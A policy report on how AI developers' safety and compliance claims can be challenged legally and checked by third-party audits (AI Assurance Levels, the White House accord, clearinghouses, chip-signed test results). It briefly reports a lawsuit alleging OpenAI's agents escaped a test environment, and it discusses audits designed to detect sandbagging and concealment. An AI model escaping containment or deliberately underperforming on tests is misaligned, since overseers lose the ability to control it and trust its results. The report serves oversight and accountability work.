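Better elicitation doesn't help once a test has become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.97 on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's results. The page counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, so the 0.97 isn't comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.24. But a developer can no longer use these tasks to argue that its best models are poor at research engineering.

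### Why a low score doesn't prove a claim false

The document reviews had similar findings. Developers often leave out information outsiders would need to check their claims, and in Mahule's sample these omissions were worse for safety than for other subjects. The reviews do not show how often the claims are false, because the researchers did not retest the models.

A developer can have good evidence that it hasn't published. It may have sent a full report to the EU's AI Office, or withheld test questions that would help someone build a weapon. A small developer may have tested its model properly but written a poor model card. A missing document is still a fair reason to give a claim less weight, especially if the developer could have published it without risk. It is evidence that the claim is false only when the claim is about the document itself, as when a company says it publishes its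 safety results but hasn't.

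## What can happen to a developer whose compliance claim is misleading?

In the United States, a company must have good evidence for an advertising claim before making it, so it can break the law even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. Such rules are much older than AI, and they apply to compliance claims that newer laws don't cover. SB 53 penalises only false statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, and the AI Act's fines for misleading statements cover only what a developer tells regulators.

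As of early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly penalised a developer for a compliance claim in a model release. But ten US states had sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Law or scheme | Who can bring a case | What can happen to the developer |
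|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | An order to stop, with fines mainly for breaking the order |
| State consumer protection laws | Attorneys general, and often consumers | Court orders and penalties |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property through the practice | Court orders and repayment; penalties of up to $2,500 per violation if a prosecutor sues |
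| US securities law | The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, and investors | Penalties and damages |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities, and in many countries competitors and consumer groups | Court orders and fines |
| Advertising self-regulation | Mostly competitors | A recommendation to change the advertisement |

### How the FTC judges a claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. It considers the overall impression, so an accurate footnote may not correct a misleading headline. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as hospital purchasing staff,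 the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the claim mentions a particular kind of evidence, the company must have that evidence, so a developer that advertises "independent testing" needs an independent test. It doesn't have to publish the results, so the unsupported claims that Mahule and Chaudhury counted in public documents are not necessarily deceptive. The developers may have had the evidence on file.

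The FTC has applied these rules to compliance claims outside AI. In 2020 it accused SkyMed, which sells emergency travel plans, of displaying a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on its website for nearly five years, although no government agency or other third party had reviewed its practices. The settlement imposed no fine, but it required SkyMed to set up a security programme and have third parties assess it.

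Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, paid $250,000 in a 2016 settlement with the FTC. The FTC alleged that the company had advertised industry-standard encryption that would help dentists meet their HIPAA duties, when the software used a weaker method of hiding data. A developer that describes a model as "designed to support" compliance could face a similar action if the technical claims around that phrase are false, even though the phrase itself promises little. The case also shows that section 5 can protect business buyers as well as consumers.

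Under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has continued to treat exaggerated claims about AI as ordinary false advertising. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. That December, however, the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. The FTC seemed more willing to act on a company's claims about its AI than on what customers might do with it.

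In October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi's source said the FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards, so it could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It had not accused either company of deception.

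### When a claim is too vague to be misleading

Companies often defend a claim by calling it puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. For example, a court would probably dismiss a case that rested only on the words "We take safety seriously," because nobody could test that claim and nearly every developer writes something similar.

"Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a statement of fact, and buyers look for it because they want to rely on it. A developer without a certificate could hardly argue that it didn't expect anyone to believe the claim. If the certificate exists but covers only the company's management system, the dispute would be over whether the advertisement led reasonable buyers to think an auditor had certified the model.

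A US judge made a similar distinction in the SEC's fraud case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached. In July 2024 he dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts, because their praise of the company's security was too general for investors to rely on. He let the case continue over a security statement on SolarWinds' website, similar to the trust pages AI developers now publish. The company claimed there to follow a NIST cybersecurity framework and described its password rules and access controls. The judge focused on the passwords and access controls, which the SEC alleged were much worse than described. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

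The puffery defence gives developers a reason to be vague, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to promise little in their frameworks. Claiming to be "aligned with best practices" is safer than claiming to have run a named test before every release, though the claim about the test is far more useful to a buyer.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI may show which safety claims courts will excuse as puffery. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which sounds like puffery. But it also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, which a court can compare with what the company did. Florida alleges that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, needed months of testing, but that OpenAI evaluated it for one week so that it could launch a day before Google's competing model.

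Florida says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation by specialists and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that it had rated GPT-4o only "medium" risk. Much of Florida's account comes from press reports and former employees, and no court has ruled on it. The argument is still important for compliance claims because a state is using a company's voluntary framework as evidence that the company's public assurances were false.

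Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. It has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

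Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that they were using an approach that had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Courts often treat phrases like "industry-leading" as puffery, but a parent could reasonably rely on the claim that the protections exist. These cases concern ChatGPT's general safety, but a claim to comply with a named law or standard would be easier to test.

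### The California lawsuits

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The attorney general could therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 was also unfair competition. A private group would find that argument harder to make, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalty.

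On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed an Unfair Competition Law suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. They want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The nonprofits' main argument is not that the companies misled anyone. In the introduction to their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Platkin LLP, they write that the companies "have been frank" about the dangers, and they quote executives' warnings at length. They don't mention SB 53 there. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

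- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting powerful models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- running AI that breaks into other people's computers
- running AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating dangers that the companies openly describe, not of making false statements. Describing dangers openly is nearly the opposite of safety-washing.

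The plaintiffs may struggle to show that they are entitled to sue, because private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it allowed a medical association to count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no formal response or ruling as of 13 November.

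California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI depends more on what the company told the public (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 16 November 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its AI agents had already escaped the test environment.

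Puffery would be a weak defence to this accusation if OpenAI's statements were as definite as the state suggests, because whether a company constantly watches its tests is a question of fact. The state would still have to prove what OpenAI promised and how far its practice fell short. The alleged assurances concern the testing of unreleased models, so even a win for California would not be a ruling on a claim in a system card.

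### When the developer sells shares

A developer's safety claims carry more legal risk once it repeats them to investors. Under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, which also covers private companies, investors who sue must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Companies face a much stricter standard for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, including the prospectus. If it contains a material false statement or is misleading because it omits a fact, people who bought those shares can generally sue the company without proving intent to deceive.

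Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated reasonably. This gives them a reason to ask for evidence behind a claim such as "we comply with our safety framework", which a marketing team might once have published without much checking. However, lawyers may remove the claim instead of testing it.

Developers can't always avoid liability by presenting a claim as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that it had never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that told investors it believed it complied with SB 53 could be liable if it didn't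 disclose that it hadn't checked, or that it knew the attorney general disagreed.

A misleading safety claim can be expensive. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX aircraft after two fatal crashes. Among other things, the SEC alleged that Boeing had publicly denied any gaps in the process of certifying the flight control system, despite having evidence of problems. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

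The same law encourages companies to describe their risks in detail. In an amended registration statement filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits quoted this warning in their lawsuit two days later. Disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to say the company misled them, but it can help someone show that the company knew about the danger. Disclosure also doesn't excuse a false statement elsewhere in the document about how the company controls that danger.

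### What EU consumer law bans

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that they would affect a consumer's choices. Several of these practices closely fit compliance claims.

| Banned practice | How a developer could do it |
|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct | Claiming to have signed the EU Code of Practice without doing so |
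| Displaying a trust or quality mark without authorisation | Putting a certifier's logo on a chatbot's website without permission |
| Falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product | Advertising a general-purpose model as "approved by the AI Office", which approves no models |

The ban on false claims of approval could also apply to advertising a consumer chatbot as ISO 42001 certified when the certificate covers only the developer's management system. A developer that signed only part of the Code should say so. xAI, for instance, signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025.

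A developer that did sign the code can still mislead consumers by breaking its commitments. Under the directive, a breach can be a misleading practice if the developer advertises that the code binds it, the commitment was firm and verifiable, and the breach would probably affect an average consumer's decision. A promise to send the AI Office a report before each release is firm enough, but an aspiration to improve safety research is not. The effect on consumers may be harder to prove, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer files reports.

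Directive 2024/825, which EU countries had to apply from 27 September 2026, also bans traders from presenting something the law requires of all products in a category as a distinctive feature of their offer. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with environmental advertising, such as boasting that a product is free of a chemical that the law already bans from every competing product. But the wording isn't limited to environmental claims.

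Whether the rule against presenting compliance as distinctive covers "EU AI Act compliant" depends on how the developer uses the phrase. A sentence in a model card that explains the developer's legal position probably doesn't break the rule. A badge on a consumer chatbot's home page, or a slogan like "the chatbot that follows EU law", might, and could therefore be unlawful even if the claim were true.

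The developer would have a reasonable defence, because the Act doesn't impose the same duties on every model. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, the systemic-risk duties apply only to the most capable models, and many older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to the preamble to Directive 2024/825, a trader may still advertise compliance with rules that apply to only some competing products. The defence would be weaker if the developer advertised its copyright policy, because every provider of a new general-purpose model must have one. No court is known to have applied the ban to an AI model.

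National authorities enforce these rules. When they act together against an infringement that affects consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

The directive protects consumers, but most compliance claims in model releases are addressed to businesses. A bank that chose a model because of a false certificate would have to rely on something else, such as its contract. A separate EU directive bans misleading advertising to businesses, but unlike the consumer directive, it doesn't list practices that are always unfair. Some countries give businesses further protection.

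### Complaints from competitors

Rival developers have the expertise to recognise a misleading claim and a commercial reason to object to it. In the US, they can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. A quicker and cheaper option is to complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body run by the nonprofit BBB National Programs. The NAD can also open cases itself.

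In *AI Washing and the Law*, Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division (NAD), describes how NAD has examined AI advertising by three large companies. NAD questioned Apple's use of "Available Now" for Apple Intelligence features that had not yet been released. It looked at whether a Google video implied that Gemini responded more quickly and smoothly than it did. It also objected that Microsoft's claims that Copilot makes people more productive relied on users' perceptions rather than objective measurements.

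All three cases concerned what a product could do or when people could get it, not whether it complied with a rule. But the objection to Microsoft's evidence would also apply to a developer that claimed its model was safer because its customers felt safer using it. A competitor could also challenge IBM's claim that its Granite models were the "first open models" to receive ISO 42001 certification, by arguing either that another developer was certified earlier or that the certificate covers a management system rather than the models.

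The NAD can't fine anyone or force a company to take part. If a company refuses to cooperate or follow a recommendation, the NAD can refer the case to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

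## What third-party attestation schemes have been proposed, and which are in use?

In an attestation scheme, an outsider checks a claim, ideally before the release, and signs a statement of what the check found. This is meant to catch misleading claims earlier than courts and regulators do, since they usually act after customers have relied on the claim.

Most third-party attestation schemes for the largest AI developers were still plans in early December 2026. Outside evaluators were testing some models for short periods before release, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of the year. More ambitious ideas, such as a federal body that assigns auditors to developers, had been proposed but not put into practice. Researchers had also built a prototype in which a secure chip signs a model's test results.

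### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain work if the proposal were adopted, but their staff also know better than most people how outside testing works in practice.

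The paper defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Simula's review of Anthropic's system card was not an audit in this sense, because the researchers worked from public documents. An ISO 42001 auditor sees confidential records, but doesn't normally verify what a developer says about a model's abilities.

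Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. They worry about "abstraction errors", where someone draws a conclusion about the whole from examining one part. For example, a tester might find that a model behaves well and conclude that the company manages its risks well. IBM's publicity for its certificate encouraged the opposite mistake, which is to draw conclusions about the model from the company's procedures.

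No single audit could rule out every error of this kind, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Readers can see from the level how much the auditor checked directly and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
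| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of release decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
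| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how well they resist deception. AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and according to the paper, some other industries wouldn't call this an audit. AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves, but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors have to assume that the other side has plenty of money and will cheat if it can.

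In January, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. Most of the outside testing that developers described in their 2026 system cards still fits that level. Evaluators typically got early versions of a model, sometimes with access to its chain of thought or to a version without safeguards, but saw little of how the company made decisions.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It estimates that AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. The last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon. These dates look optimistic. For example, AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, but the programme to accredit them was still only a recommendation in the same paper.

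Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. The estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small next to their revenue. For a small company or a university, even AAL-1 could cost more than the rest of the release.

The paper also proposes that audit findings should expire. A company can change a model, its filters or the software around it at any time, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. By comparison, an ISO 42001 certificate normally lasts three years.

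The proposal would also let companies fix problems before the auditor published its results. This already happens in government testing, where the UK and US institutes have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Such fixes are good for safety but make favourable reports harder to interpret, because readers wouldn't necessarily know whether the company passed at the first attempt.

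### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer writes in a system card: "We tested this model before release as our safety framework requires, and its hacking abilities were below our threshold."

At AAL-1, auditors would spend a few weeks running their own hacking tests. They might report that they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would partly support the second half of the claim. They could say little about the first half, because they would have seen few records of what the company did. They would also have to trust the company's statement that it released the version they tested.

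AAL-2 auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they got the same scores. They would read the release checklist and ask staff whether anyone had skipped a step. They would also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. To confirm that the tested model and the released one were the same model, they would compare statistical patterns in their outputs. This comparison could have shown which model Google's Deep Think was running on in February.

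With AAL-3 access, auditors could discover something the claim leaves out, such as a more capable version that the company used internally and never tested. If the company had falsified its logs to hide that version, auditors with AAL-4 access would also have records from the hardware.

AAL-2 would be enough for most buyers to treat this claim as well supported. But the claim could pass at every level even if the company had set the threshold absurdly high, because an auditor can establish that a model scored below the threshold without showing that the threshold is sensible.

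A common objection is that an audit against weak rules proves little. Gallagher raised it about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Brundage and his co-authors partly agree, writing that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. They also want auditors to choose their own measures of success and to compare a company with the law and the industry's best practices, as well as with its own policy.

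That reply would be more convincing if the industry's practices were better. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks low scores, so an auditor may often have to report that a company followed a weak framework.

Even so, many disputes about compliance depend on simple facts that outsiders can't check. The Midas Project's best allegation against OpenAI is that the company didn't assess its newest models for loss of control in the way its framework describes. An auditor with access to the records could probably settle that in a few days. Compliance claims are still worth checking, though the objection is a good reason not to treat a successful audit as proof of safety.

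### The White House accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the title doesn't limit the accord to future technology.

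In two pages, the accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
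3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and large companies handle their financial accounts in much the same way. But financial auditors work under detailed rules about their qualifications, independence and methods. Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, three weeks of testing and several years of unrestricted access would both count, despite being at different assurance levels.

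The four layers also do not specify how much the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the results. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

The article discloses that Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, while a research group like METR might have to change how it works or lose the business. Her description of the gap is still accurate. She also acknowledges that her profession isn't qualified to do everything. Its members know how to examine controls and evidence, whereas technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them.

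The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

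Under these deadlines, companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. The board could hold its first compliance review on the day the standards are due, when an auditor would have had little to examine. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

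A developer that releases a model in January could therefore truthfully claim that it has hired an independent auditor under the White House accord, even if the auditor has not yet checked anything. Hiring an auditor is almost no evidence about the model itself, so buyers should ask what the auditor has examined and concluded.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a first step. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

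Advertising law could still give the promise some legal force. A company that told customers about an independent audit that never happened could be making a deceptive claim under the FTC Act, even if the audit was voluntary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines. He is well placed to know what the companies promised, but he may be reluctant to sue them over an arrangement he helped to run.

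### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Critics of this arrangement expect auditors to be lenient with clients who could replace them, and several proposals are meant to remove that incentive.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would still fund the system, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

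The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. A White House that wanted to influence audits might find it easier to pressure one clearinghouse than a dozen competing firms.

The group also writes that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September, but it fairly describes most of the testing that developers cite.

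Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets, in which every AI company must buy the services of a private regulator. Companies choose their regulator, but only from those that the government has licensed to achieve the outcomes it wants. A lenient regulator might attract more customers, but the government could take away its licence if its customers caused too much harm.

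That threat works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or wrong medical advice. For a rare catastrophe, the government might have no bad outcomes to measure until it was too late. It would have to judge regulators by their methods instead, and so do much of the work that the licences were supposed to spare it.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects accounting firms. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. The reform improved supervision but didn't remove the conflict of interest, because public companies in the US still choose and pay their own auditors. For AAL-3 audits, Brundage and colleagues would go further and require someone other than the audited company to pay.

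| Scheme | Status | Who vets the auditor | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Nobody named | The developer | The developer |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | AAL-1 in use; AAL-2 proposed | An accreditation programme, from AAL-2 | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| AAL-3 audits | Proposed | The same, plus a body that inspects the audit | Not settled | Someone other than the developer |
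| Federal clearinghouse | Proposed | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through opt-in fees |
| Licensed private regulators | Proposed | The government, through licences | The developer | The developer |

There is good evidence from outside AI that these arrangements matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

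The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The auditors' work was also easier to check than it would be in AI, because a second person could measure the same chimney. Two competent teams can get very different scores from the same AI model, as METR and Anthropic apparently did with the predecessor of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A clearinghouse would therefore struggle to tell a dishonest auditor from one who used a weaker method. Still, the results suggest that honest reporting depends heavily on who hires the auditor.

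Companies can also voluntarily make a reviewer more independent of them. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on removing posts, through a trust, so it can't simply withdraw the money when it dislikes a ruling. Two days after the accord, the board published an open letter titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). A trust protects the reviewer's income, but the company still has a large say in what the reviewer may look at.

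None of this stops a developer that expects a bad report from staying out of a clearinghouse funded by opt-in fees. Brundage and his co-authors similarly argue that voluntary audits burden responsible companies and leave the public exposed to the others. Buyers could change that by refusing to deal with unaudited developers, and governments could start by requiring audits of the models they buy.

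### What the law requires so far

Legislators have moved more slowly than the people writing proposals. California's SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluators, though Governor Newsom has since signed a separate bill on independent audits. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models.

In Congress, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June, has a section headed "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections", but the draft has no legal effect. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

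Even a compulsory audit can achieve little if legislators define its scope badly. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have certain AI hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law seems to have been too narrow to change much.

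Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found reports from 18 (*Null Compliance*). The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it didn't apply. The EU's exemption for open-source models is similarly hard to check, because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify.

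The centre warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect most people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The accord covers the most important risks reasonably well, because it names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It is weaker on the harms that affect most people, since the four layers don't mention everyday harms such as discrimination or dangerous advice. Whether it mainly protects companies will depend on what the auditors are free to report.

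The four levels proposed by Brundage and his co-authors have a wider scope, with audits that would also cover social effects, such as addiction to AI, and harm to users from errors. But the wider an audit's scope, the more its conclusions depend on judgment. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes in a companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that it is still very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

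### How much of an audit can be public?

An audit supports a public claim only if the public can learn something from it, yet developers have good reasons to keep parts of it secret. A full report could show criminals how to bypass a safeguard or help a competitor copy a training method.

Brundage and colleagues suggest two versions of each audit report. The board, senior managers and in some cases regulators would get the full text. Everyone else would get a summary in a standard format, giving the scope, assurance level, conclusions and the reasons for them, much like the split between SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports. This arrangement works if readers can trust the summary to be faithful, so the auditor should write it and be free to object publicly if the company changes it.

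Federal officials review frontier models under a voluntary framework that the government has not published. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They asked only for the rules of the process, not for the results on any particular model. If nobody outside knows what officials check, customers learn very little from a developer's statement that it went through federal review.

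### Results signed by a chip

Cryptography can prove that someone ran a test on a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't see inside.

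An audit of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The computer loads the program into the sealed environment. The chip calculates a hash of it, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes a single character of the program, the hash changes.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to the program they agreed on.
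4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions. Only the sealed program can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secret.
5. The program calculates hashes of the model and the questions, runs the test and works out the score.
6. The chip signs a record that contains the hashes and the score. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

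The record proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. A developer couldn't test a safer model and attach the result to a different one, or train on the questions after seeing them. The record would also remove the confusion over versions in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, because a hash identifies exactly one set of weights.

The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Google's August plan applies a similar idea to a commercial model, Flash Lite, which would be tested on confidential questions in an encrypted environment.

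Running a model in a sealed environment need not slow it down much. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, at below 7% for typical requests to a language model and close to zero for the largest models. The extra computing time shouldn't prevent an audit, though an audit also takes other work, such as preparing the software and persuading both sides to approve it.

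A signed score can still mislead, because the chip cannot check whether the questions were good, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or whether the model was sandbagging. METR and Anthropic got very different scores when they tested the predecessor of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both scores would have carried valid signatures if they had used such a system.

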